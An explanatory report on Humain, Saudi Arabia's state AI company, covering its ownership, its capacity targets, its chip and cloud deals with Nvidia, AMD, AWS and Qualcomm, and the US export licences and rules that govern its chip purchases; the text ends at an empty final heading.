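# Humain: Saudi Arabia's state AI company and its American chip and cloud deals

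## What is Humain, and who owns it?

Humain is a Saudi state company that builds data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), sells their processing power, and develops AI models and software. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched it on 12 May 2025, a day before US President Donald Trump landed in Riyadh. Its chairman is Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister and chairman of PIF, according to PIF's launch press release, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025). Tareq Amin, a Jordanian-American technologist, has been chief executive since May 2025. Before that, he ran Aramco Digital, a subsidiary of the state oil company Saudi Aramco, according to the Milken Institute's biography, *Tareq Amin*. In November 2026, Aramco took a 49% stake in Humain, leaving PIF with 51%.

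Humain is part of Vision 2030, the Saudi plan to depend less on oil, which has historically brought in about 80% of the country's export revenue. Soliman (2025), in *Saudi Arabia's AI ambition, and what it means for the United States*, described the aim as selling computing power as a service to emerging markets in Africa and Asia, with the kingdom's cheap energy as its main advantage. Saudi Arabia is pursuing that aim through Humain. PIF and Aramco now state a broader ambition, which is for the company to become one of the world's leading exporters of AI.

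### Compute, chips and megawatts

"Compute" is the industry's term for the processing power that AI models need. Developers use it for training, when they build a model by running enormous amounts of data through it, and then for inference, when the finished model responds to users. Both run on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia and AMD design, which carry out many simple calculations at once. A large data centre holds tens of thousands of these chips, along with equipment to connect and cool them.

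Builders give the size of such a site in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW), the electrical power it can supply to its computers. Power limits how many chips can run there, and it stays the same when the owner replaces old chips. But a data centre can have its full power supply and no chips, so its size in megawatts doesn't show how many chips it has.

The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, uses a rule of thumb of roughly 500,000 chips to a gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts a chip, including each chip's share of the cooling and networking. The ratio varies with the chip and the design of the site. In May 2025 Amin told the Financial Times that he expected 18,000 Nvidia chips to fill a first 50 MW facility and 180,000 to fill 500 MW, according to Arab News' *PIF's HUMAIN to launch $10bn AI fund in global tech push* (2025). That works out at about 2.8 kilowatts a chip, or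 360,000 chips to a gigawatt. Conversions between Humain's gigawatts and chips are therefore likely to be off by about a third.

### What went into the company

At the launch, PIF gave Humain the job of bringing together various data centre projects and buying hardware for them. By October 2025, PIF had also transferred to it the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), previously a separate company wholly owned by PIF. Humain credits a government agency, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, as co-developer of its Arabic language model, ALLaM.

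Aramco's contribution is less clear. When it first agreed in outline to join, its AI assets included Aramco Digital, Amin's old company, and a data centre with 19,000 chips from the American firm Groq, according to Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*. Groq's chips, which it calls language processing units, do only inference. PIF and Aramco's statement on the finished deal mentioned "AI, compute, and digital assets" without listing them, so the earlier account may not match exactly what Aramco transferred. Humain was already working with Groq by then. In August 2025 Amin told Semafor that the two companies hosted what they call the world's largest inference hub, with users in more than 130 countries. The hub is probably the same data centre.

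### What it sells

Humain divides its work into infrastructure, cloud, data and models, and applications. It calls these four layers a "full stack", meaning that one supplier provides everything from the data center to the software people use. Humain is also an investor.

Data centres and cloud are Humain's core business, and it earns money from them in two ways, which Amin described to Martin (2026) in *The 'Switzerland' of AI*. For hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest clouds, Humain builds to order and the customer buys the GPUs. Humain also sells inference directly. A customer's software sends a request to a model in Humain's marketplace and gets the answer back. The distinction matters when counting Humain's chips, because some of the data-centre capacity it builds will hold chips that belong to somebody else.

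Humain's work on models is much smaller in scale. It trained ALLaM, which it describes as "Arabic-first", on about 4,000 GPUs, which Amin compared with the hundreds of thousands at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He thinks the region will need time to produce a frontier model. Until then, he wants to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to make Humain a neutral marketplace for them, hence "Switzerland" in the interview's title. Humain has partnerships with Reflection AI, an American company that is helping to improve ALLaM, and with Mistral of France. It has also built a platform on M3, an open model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to a Bloomberg report that Martin cites. Most recently, on 11 November 2026, Amin presented plans to make a model with 3 trillion parameters available in Saudi Arabia in December. *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout,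 HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026) described it as the largest open-weight model in the world.

Humain also offers software and some hardware for offices and consumers. *From launch to IPO* (Arab News, 2026) lists the chatbot Humain Chat and a line of computers called Horizon. The main product for businesses is Humain One, an AI operating system that Amin launched in October 2025 as "Humain 1" (Saba and Ramadan, Reuters, 2025). Humain plans to sell it through the online marketplace of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and to run it in AWS's data centres around the world. It could therefore sell Humain One abroad without using any chips in Saudi Arabia. An education programme, Humain+, is expected in 2027.

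Humain invested $3 billion in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, before Musk merged it into SpaceX. Amin also planned to launch a $10 billion venture capital fund in the summer of 2025. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he was still talking about launching it by the end of the year, perhaps at a larger size. Amin says Humain will invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to setting up a workforce in the country.

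Humain's agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and AWS almost entirely serve the first of these businesses, with nearly all the chips going to customers' work. ALLaM's 4,000 GPUs would need 8 to 11 MW at the two ratios above, while Humain plans thousands of megawatts. The chip makers, too, see Humain first as a buyer of hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned it three times on one earnings call in November 2025 (Kahn, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*).

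### From PIF alone to PIF and Aramco

The change of ownership took a year. On 28 October 2025, PIF and Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contracts. PIF (2025) announced that Aramco would acquire "a significant minority stake" in Humain but did not give a percentage or price. The two sides still needed final agreements and regulators' approval.

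The closing of Aramco's purchase of 49% of Humain was announced on Sunday 1 November 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). Aramco holds the stake through a wholly owned subsidiary. Under the joint statement, reproduced in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026), the terms are 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, plus the assets. Aramco pays the cash to Humain rather than to PIF, so the company gets new money to build with.

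Aramco is contributing assets as well as about $2.6 billion in cash for its 49% stake in Humain, and neither owner has published a value for the assets. Headlines such as Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) mention only the cash. That figure alone would value all of Humain at about $5.3 billion, which is a floor at best. Aramco's quarterly results two days later again described the deal as a transfer of assets and about $2.6 billion in cash, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026).

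In return, Aramco expects to run AI in its own oil and gas operations on Humain's infrastructure, and to earn more from digital assets it already had. Control of Humain has changed little. PIF keeps the majority, the new shareholder is the state's oil company, and the closing statement mentions no change of chairman. TradeArabia's *HUMAIN launches new programme to build next-gen AI Talent* (2026) still described Humain as "a PIF company" on 12 November, which is accurate if it means majority-owned. Private investors have no share in the company itself yet, though Amin wants to list it in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Humain has also begun to borrow, most recently through the deals reported in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

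### How large it plans to be

Humain and its owners have announced several conflicting targets for the capacity the company intends to build. The first came from Amin's Financial Times interview in May 2025, which EnterpriseAM also summarised. He repeated most of it at an AMD event a month later, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN & AMD target 6GW of AI compute by 2034*.

| Date of statement or report | Target | Where it appeared |
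|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1.9 GW by 2030, 6.6 GW by 2034 | Amin's Financial Times interview, in EnterpriseAM |
| June 2025 | 1.9 GW by 2030, 6 GW by 2034 | Amin at the AMD event, in Middle East AI News |
| October 2025 | About 6 GW, no year | Amin in Riyadh, in Saba and Ramadan |
| 7 September 2026 | 3 GW, no year | Amin's interview with Martin |
| 9 September 2026 | 1.9 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | Humain's roadmap, in Hancock |
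| 1 November 2026 | 3 GW by 2030 | PIF and Aramco's closing statement, in Abdel Azim |

Middle East AI News presented the gigawatt figures in the June 2025 row as targets for Humain's joint venture with AMD alone. Amin was more likely giving figures for the whole company, because the venture's announced size was 500 MW over five years.

Humain therefore has two capacity figures for 2030, 1.9 GW and 3 GW. The data centre assets that Aramco brought probably don't explain the difference, because Amin had already told Martin in early September that 3 GW was what Humain had "declared", two days before Hancock published the roadmap with the 1.9 GW figure. The closing statement doesn't attribute the 3 GW to the deal either. It gives that figure in the standard description of Humain near the end, while the passage about what the deal will achieve mentions capacity by 2030 without a number. The two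 figures may cover different things, such as capacity with and without the sites that Humain builds for hyperscalers, but neither the company nor its owners have said so. The 3 GW figure is the better one to hold Humain to, because it is the latest and both shareholders have put their names to it. Nobody has publicly revised the 2034 target of over 6 GW.

The gap between 1.9 GW and 3 GW is large. At the two chip ratios, the lower figure means 680,000 to 950,000 chips and the higher one 1.1 million to 1.5 million. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures that Hancock cites, so the higher target is more than six times that total.

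Amin said construction costs $11 million to $12 million a megawatt, or $33 billion to $36 billion for 3 GW. His May 2025 estimate of $77 billion for the full 6.6 GW is almost the same rate. Both estimates appear to exclude chips. Hyperscalers buy their own chips for the buildings Humain puts up for them, but Humain must pay for the chips everywhere else. At those rates, Aramco's $2.6 billion would build roughly 220 to 240 MW.

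## What did Nvidia, AMD, AWS and Qualcomm agree to, and what has been built?

Nvidia, AMD, AWS and Qualcomm announced partnerships with Humain in May 2025, around the time of Trump's visit, and all four have since announced larger plans. Much less is running than has been announced, and the only working capacity from these four suppliers that Humain seems to have quantified is 1.1 MW of Nvidia chips, in September 2026.

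Almost everything public about the deals comes from press releases. Nearly all the quantities in them are maximums ("up to"), and they include no price per chip or delivery schedule. Humain must have signed purchase contracts for some hardware, because Nvidia and AMD systems are working in Saudi Arabia, but neither side has published the terms. Shipments of advanced chips need a US export licence.

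### Nvidia

On 13 May 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced that Humain would build data centres with "a projected capacity of up to 500 megawatts" over five years and fill them with several hundred thousand GPUs. The first phase was to be 18,000 GB300s, which combine Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs with its Grace processors. The release describes the project as Humain's investment and mentions no money from Nvidia. Nvidia offers training for Saudi developers and sells its Omniverse software for simulating factories and robots.

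HUMAIN (2025) expanded the plan six months later, announcing on 19 November that it would deploy up to 600,000 of Nvidia's "latest AI infrastructure technologies" over three years, partly in the United States, where it had not operated before. Its American partner is Global AI, a New York company. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* counts all 600,000 as GPUs. That is the natural reading, but the phrase could include other equipment. At the two chip ratios used earlier, that many GPUs would need 1.2 to 1.7 GW. It is unclear how many would go to each country.

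The 600,000 figure replaces the May figure, so the two shouldn't be added together. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* describes it as an expansion of the same plan. For Saudi Arabia alone, 500 MW is still the number to use, since Humain was repeating it in its announcements in September 2026.

On 29 December 2025 Amin wrote on LinkedIn that Humain had received its first shipment of Nvidia's latest GPUs and would have everything "up and running before the start of the new year", according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). He didn't say how many had arrived. Neither Humain nor Nvidia appears to have announced since then that all 18,000 are in the country, so outsiders can't tell whether the first phase is complete.

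The capacity Humain has since described is far smaller. It launched an AI cloud on Nvidia chips at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh that opened on 31 August 2026. Ismail (2026) reported in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* that the cloud had 1.1 MW in operation, with 35.1 MW planned by 2027. It runs on HGX B300 systems, a different product from the GB300, with Blackwell Ultra GPUs in more conventional servers. Humain's later plans allow 14 MW for about 6,000 B300s. At that rate, 1.1 MW is enough for about 470 chips, less than 3% of the number in the first phase.

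More Nvidia chips may be running for individual customers outside the cloud, but Humain had expected to be much further along. In 2025 it was building sites in Riyadh and Dammam, aiming for 100 MW at each and a launch in early 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*.

Humain also said that customers were using more than 90% of the cloud's capacity. This is weak evidence that demand exceeds supply, because one or two large customers could fill 470 chips, though Middle East AI News took it as confirmation. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce is already a customer and uses the cloud for inspections, fraud detection and business registration.

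On 22 October 2026 Humain announced a further 84 MW, or about 27,000 GPUs. The details come from The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), as relayed in EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026):

| Part of the expansion | Chips | For whom | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 MW of HGX B300 | About 6,000 | Not stated | Deployment starts in the last quarter of 2026 |
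| 50 MW of Vera Rubin | About 21,000, including the 20 MW below | An unnamed US customer | June 2027 |
| 20 MW of Vera Rubin | Included above | Humain's cloud | July or August 2027 |

Vera Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. Both Vera Rubin projects were still subject to final agreements, so the 14 MW of B300s was the firmest part of the plan. Humain published no contract value.

EconoTimes noted that Humain hadn't said whether the 84 MW counted towards its earlier targets. Probably 34 MW of it did, and only the 50 MW for the American customer was new. The 34 MW for Humain's cloud consists of 14 MW of B300s and 20 MW of Vera Rubin. Added to the 1.1 MW already running, it comes to 35.1 MW, exactly the figure Humain had given in September for its cloud in 2027. The chips in the whole expansion are 4.5% of the 600,000 that Humain planned to deploy by late 2028.

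The two loan agreements that Humain signed on 8 November 2026 with Infra, the Saudi state's National Infrastructure Fund, are more binding than anything in the suppliers' releases. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides the $667 million into up to $293 million for GPUs, enough for about 25 MW, and up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. Humain is preparing power for about forty times as much capacity as the loans will fill with chips. Building in this order is reasonable because chips lose value much faster than substations.

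### AMD and Cisco

AMD (2025) announced, also on 13 May 2025, that it and Humain would invest up to $10 billion to deploy 500 MW over five years, in computing centres "stretching from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia to the United States". Humain is responsible for the buildings, power and fibre links. AMD provides the chips and ROCm, the software used to program them. The release doesn't give each company's share of the $10 billion, so it's unclear how much AMD is financing purchases of its own products.

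The sum works out to $20 million a megawatt. Amin estimates that construction alone would take $11 million to $12 million a megawatt, more than half of that.

AMD's release had one early milestone, "multi-exaflop capacity by early 2026". An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. A few hundred current AI chips can reach two exaflops at the low numerical precision common in AI work, so Humain could meet the milestone with a megawatt or two of power.

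In November 2025 the plan became a three-way joint venture with Cisco, the American networking equipment maker. AMD (2025) said all three companies would be founding investors, and the venture would start operating in 2026 and build up to 1 GW by 2030. The first phase is 100 MW, using AMD's MI450 chips in Humain's data centres. AMD and Cisco are to be the venture's exclusive technology partners, which doesn't stop Humain from buying Nvidia's chips for its other sites.

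The companies announced only "plans to establish" the venture, and did not disclose the shareholdings or how much each would invest. They presented it as the next stage of the May partnership, so the 1 GW most likely includes the original 500 MW.

At LEAP, Humain announced that systems with AMD's MI355X chips and Cisco networking were live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers there and abroad, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). Humain did not give the systems' size in megawatts or chips, and whether they add up to several exaflops is unknown. The announcement came about half a year after the "early 2026" date in AMD's release, though the systems may have started running earlier.

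The MI355X is from an earlier generation than the MI450, so these systems are probably not the joint venture's first 100 MW. To stay on schedule, the venture must start operating by the end of December, and there is no public sign yet that the first phase is running.

### AWS

AWS has two Saudi projects of similar cost, and news reports often mix them up. One is its own cloud region, which doesn't depend on Humain. The other is the "AI Zone" it's developing with Humain in Riyadh.

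A region is a group of data centres from which AWS sells its whole range of services, including storage, databases, ordinary computing and AI. Amazon announced its Saudi region in March 2024, in *AWS to launch an infrastructure Region in the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, more than a year before Humain existed. AWS planned to invest over $5.3 billion of its own money and open the region in 2026 with three "availability zones". These are separate sites with their own power and cooling, so a failure at one doesn't stop the others. At LEAP, Amazon said the region was on track to launch in December 2026. There were no reports by 5 December that it had opened.

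AWS and Humain announced the AI Zone in May 2025. According to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption*, they planned to invest "$5 billion-plus" between them, which AWS described as in addition to its investment in the region. The money covers AWS services and training for Saudi workers as well as chips and buildings. The companies didn't say how much each would pay, but a later remark by an AWS manager suggests that AWS may be paying most of it. She said the $5.3 billion region was part of more than $10.3 billion in AWS capital investments in the kingdom, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *أمازون ويب" تستثمر 10.3 مليار دولار في السعودية .. ومنطقة سحابية في ديسمبر* (2026). The difference is $5 billion, the size of the joint plan.

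Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (November 2025) announced plans to "provide, deploy and manage up to 150,000 AI accelerators" in the AI Zone, but gave no completion date. The accelerators would be a mix of Nvidia's GB300s and Amazon's own Trainium chips. Saudi Gazette described all 150,000 as Nvidia GPUs, which overstates Nvidia's share. Humain also joined AWS's reseller programme, so it can sell AWS services to its own customers.

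Then, at LEAP, AWS and Humain gave the zone's capacity as up to 50 MW by 2028. *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028* (Rijo, 2026) treated this as the November commitment in different units. (The headline also attaches the region's $5.3 billion to the AI Zone.) But 50 MW is too little for the 150,000 chips in the November commitment, since it leaves a third of a kilowatt for each and the usual allowance is 2 to 2.8 kilowatts. Trainium chips draw less power than Nvidia's, but a mixture of the two would still need more than that.

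At the usual allowance of 2 to 2.8 kW per chip, 50 MW can power 18,000 to 25,000 chips, while 150,000 would need 300 to 420 MW. Either the 50 MW is a first phase or the companies have cut back the plan. Amin called the zone the start of a "multi-gigawatt journey" in November, which makes the first explanation more likely. Either way, 50 MW is the better figure to plan around because it is more recent and has a date. AWS and Humain haven't reported that any part of the zone has opened.

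### Qualcomm

Qualcomm, best known for mobile phone processors, is a newcomer to AI data centres. In May 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Humain, a statement of intent that normally commits neither side to buy or sell anything. In October 2025 the companies announced that Humain was aiming to install 200 MW of Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 systems, starting in 2026. The announcement described a target and gave no price, although people often call it an order. Qualcomm scheduled the AI250 for 2027, so any systems installed in 2026 would have to be AI200s.

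Both products are for inference only, whereas Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs can also train models. The two jobs make different demands on a chip. In training, the system runs a large batch of examples through the model, works out how each of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns) contributed to the errors, and adjusts them all. It repeats these steps a huge number of times, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. When thousands of chips share the work, they must combine their results at every step, so the connections between them have to be very fast.

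Inference doesn't change the parameters, so one chip or a small group can answer a request without exchanging data with the rest of the data centre. A language model writes its answer one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and for each token the chip must read the parameters from memory again. For a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, that means reading 70 gigabytes and doing about 140 billion calculations per token. A chip that reads 3.5 terabytes a second and performs a million billion calculations a second would spend 20 milliseconds on the reading and 0.14 milliseconds on the arithmetic. Operators narrow the gap by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them, but memory speed is often still the limit.

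A chip designed only for inference can therefore have less arithmetic capacity, weaker long-distance connections and more memory. Qualcomm gave each AI200 card 768 gigabytes of low-power memory similar to that in phones, while a Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 gigabytes of a faster, more expensive kind. The AI200 can hold a large model on few cards but reads each parameter more slowly, and the AI250 is supposed to read faster. Qualcomm's chips would suit the part of Humain's business that sells answers from models in its marketplace. They would be of little use to a customer who wanted to train a frontier model, so 200 MW of them isn't interchangeable with 200 MW of GPUs.

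The first named user is Adobe, the American software company. According to TelecomTV, Humain announced at LEAP that Adobe would move some work, captioning data for AI, onto Qualcomm "Dragonfly" chips in Humain's data centres. Humain called this the first deployment of its kind on the platform. The announcement implies that at least some Qualcomm hardware is installed or nearly installed, but Humain gave no quantity, and captioning for one customer in one region could be a small job.

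### Why the announcements don't add up to a total

The figures above add up to 3.8 to 4.4 GW when chips are converted to megawatts, but that total counts a lot of capacity more than once. Nvidia's 600,000-chip plan includes its original 500 MW and probably the 84 MW expansion too. AMD's 1 GW most likely includes its first 500 MW. The AI Zone appears under both AWS and Nvidia because AWS will fill part of it with Nvidia's GB300s.

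The latest plans alone for each chip maker total roughly 2.4 to 2.9 GW, if the AI Zone is counted as part of Nvidia's share. An unknown portion of that capacity would be in the United States. All of it would count toward Humain's target of 3 GW by 2030, not add to it.

In the table, "contracted" means a firm purchase or supply agreement whose size is public.

| Supplier | Announced | Contracted | Running |
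|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 500 MW in Saudi Arabia by 2030; up to 600,000 chips in Saudi Arabia and the US by late 2028 | No public figure; 70 MW awaited final agreements in October 2026 | 1.1 MW in Humain's cloud, September 2026; any other capacity unknown |
| AMD, with Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030, starting with 100 MW | No public figure | MI355X systems of unknown size |
| AWS, AI Zone | Up to 150,000 chips, no date; up to 50 MW by 2028 | No public figure | None reported |
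| AWS, own cloud region | $5.3 billion; no megawatt figure | AWS is building it for itself | Due December 2026; no reported opening by 5 December |
| Qualcomm | 200 MW, starting in 2026 | No public figure | Unknown; Adobe is the first named user |

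## What has the US government allowed Humain to buy, and on what terms?

In November 2025 the US government approved the sale to Humain of AI chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, the only quantity it has publicly approved for the company. On the same day, Humain announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many. Chips for Humain's American sites need no export licence, but shipments of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia do. The government has not published the conditions of the 2025 approval. Since November 2026 a rule has limited how much computing power a Saudi data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

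### Why a Saudi buyer needs permission

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. Its rules also cover foreign-made products that depend on American technology, including Nvidia's chips, which a Taiwanese company makes.

BIS began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the controls to many other countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. It chose these countries from lists it already kept for other purposes. Saudi Arabia is on one of these lists, Country Group D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The 2023 rules also required a licence for sales to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products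 and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Saudi Arabia was in the middle tier, with most of the world. Each middle-tier country would have had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* put at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could have doubled its quota by giving Washington certain assurances.

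US export law measures a chip's power by its TPP, which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. If a chip can work with several lengths, the highest result counts. Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster, and the multiplication partly corrects for that. NVIDIA gives the speed of a Blackwell Ultra GPU, the kind in a GB300, as 15,000 trillion operations a second with four-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 60,000, and the Saudi quota would have been about 13,000 GB300s, or 26,000 if doubled. The kingdom could have received more, because approved data-centre operators had a separate route.

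In May 2025, the month Humain launched, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. That removed the prospect of a quota but left companies unsure which parts of the older system still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In practice, Humain still needed permission, which took six months to get.

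### The approval of November 2025

The Commerce Department issued its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* on 19 November 2025, while the Saudi crown prince was visiting the United States. It authorised sales of up to 35,000 chips to Humain and G42, a state-run AI company in Abu Dhabi. The wording leaves some doubt about whether that figure was for both companies combined, but Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported it as the amount for each.

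Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) valued 35,000 GB300s at roughly $1 billion, or about $29,000 a chip. Commerce probably meant 35,000 GPUs, although Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs, and counting modules would let Humain buy 70,000. Commerce called them "chips", and $1 billion would be far too little for 70,000 GPUs.

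At 2 kilowatts a chip, 35,000 chips need about 70 MW. At the 2.8 kilowatts implied by Amin's own figures, they need 98 MW. Both figures are small next to Humain's target of 3 GW, but the approval gives one company 2.1 billion TPP, which is 2.7 times the AI Diffusion Rule's basic quota for the whole kingdom. It is also enough for serious AI development. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists the chips that xAI had in its Colossus cluster in June 2025. Working with eight-bit numbers, 35,000 GB300s would have about 30% of that cluster's computing power.

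Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor compliance. It did not list the requirements and said only that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests some details were still open. The statement doesn't say who may inspect Humain's sites, which customers may use the chips, or whether Humain must avoid equipment from Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker.

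Whatever the conditions are, they did not delay deliveries for long. Saudi Gazette reported that Humain's first shipment of Nvidia chips had arrived by 29 December, less than six weeks after the approval. By September 2026, Humain also had AMD systems working in the kingdom. These deliveries show that Washington has cleared some hardware, but not how much of the 35,000 allowance Humain has used. The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have announced a larger allowance since, but it could have granted one privately, because US law generally keeps individual export licences confidential.

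### Which plans need further approval

Humain's announced Nvidia projects would pass 35,000 chips in mid-2027. The table assumes they are all in Saudi Arabia and counts each chip as one GB300.

| Nvidia project | Chips | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, announced May 2025 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Humain's cloud, running in September 2026 | About 470 | About 18,500 |
| B300s, from the last quarter of 2026 | About 6,000 | About 24,500 |
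| Vera Rubin, June to August 2027 | About 21,000 | About 45,500 |

The plans for 2026 therefore fit within the approval, but those for 2027 exceed it. The excess is probably larger than the chip count suggests, because Vera Rubin chips are newer and faster than GB300s. Commerce approved the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s, which Bloomberg took to mean equivalent computing power, so each Vera Rubin chip should count as more than one GB300.

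Humain might not have to fit all the Vera Rubin chips into its own allowance. About 15,000 of them, or 50 MW, are for the unnamed US customer. If that customer buys its own chips, as hyperscalers do, it may need a licence in its own name. Humain's allowance would then have to cover only about 6,000 Vera Rubin chips, which it could do if BIS counted each as no more than 1.75 GB300s.

AMD's chips presumably count toward the approval too. The first 100 MW of its joint venture with Humain and Cisco would hold 36,000 to 50,000 chips at the usual ratios of chips to power, so it could use up the whole approval even if Humain bought nothing from Nvidia. AWS and Humain will also need permission for the chips in their AI Zone. Most of Humain's plans for Saudi Arabia therefore depend on licences that nobody has announced.

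### Why the UAE has easier access

The UAE received the same approval as Saudi Arabia in November 2025, but it now has much better terms. On 10 July 2026 Commerce moved it to Country Group A:5, a list of close partners that face the lightest export rules. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, that the UAE government and approved companies can now buy advanced chips without a licence. The companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American firms operating in the country, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. Amazon can therefore send chips to its own data centres in the UAE without a licence, but it needs one to send the same chips to Riyadh.

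The Commerce Department gave reasons for promoting the UAE but, as far as is publicly known, none for leaving Saudi Arabia where it was. It cited the UAE's decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also cited the UAE's position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. Saudi Arabia is also an American partner against Iran, so Washington was most likely rewarding the UAE for its actions in 2026 and its larger economic ties. None of the published reasons concerns Humain's security or its handling of chips.

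### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, exactly a year after the approvals, BIS brought in a rule that affects Humain as both a buyer of chips and a seller of computing power. The rule formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restores the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It is now clear that Saudi Arabia, as a D:4 country, needs licences.

BIS also extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. In those five countries, it exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the US. Morrison Foerster mentions no such exemption for D:4 countries, so Humain's American customers and partners probably can't avoid a licence by owning the chips themselves.

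The bigger change is to remote use of the chips, which the new rule is meant to bring into line with the controls on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could therefore legally rent one in another country.

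It does so by controlling the chips, not the cloud service. A supplier needs a licence if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The control covers data centres anywhere, including the UAE. It also applies when an owner changes the use of chips it already has, so Humain can't import chips for Saudi customers and later rent them to a large Chinese customer without a licence.

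"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. Each GB300 has a TPP of 60,000, so the threshold is equivalent to 200 GB300s, fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks hold. They would draw about 0.4 MW and cost less than $6 million at the price above. Even training ALLaM took twenty times as many GPUs.

In September 2026, 200 chips would have been over 40% of Humain's cloud, but they would be less than 2% of the 35.1 MW planned for 2027. Splitting a Chinese customer's work between Riyadh and Dammam wouldn't avoid the limit if the sites were networked to share it, because the rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres. It's less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them combined. Morrison Foerster's summary suggests a combined total, and Humain would be wise to count that way.

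Humain must now find out who ultimately owns its larger customers. This is fairly simple when a company rents a block of GPUs, but harder with inference, where thousands of customers may send requests to the same chips and none has a fixed share. The rule applies to customers, regardless of where the software comes from. Humain could probably continue to offer Saudi users its platform based on MiniMax's open model, since those users, not MiniMax, would be using the computing power.

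Data centres that were already over the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Such restrictions would be a severe penalty for Humain, which still needs permission for most of the chips it wants.

### The argument over the sales

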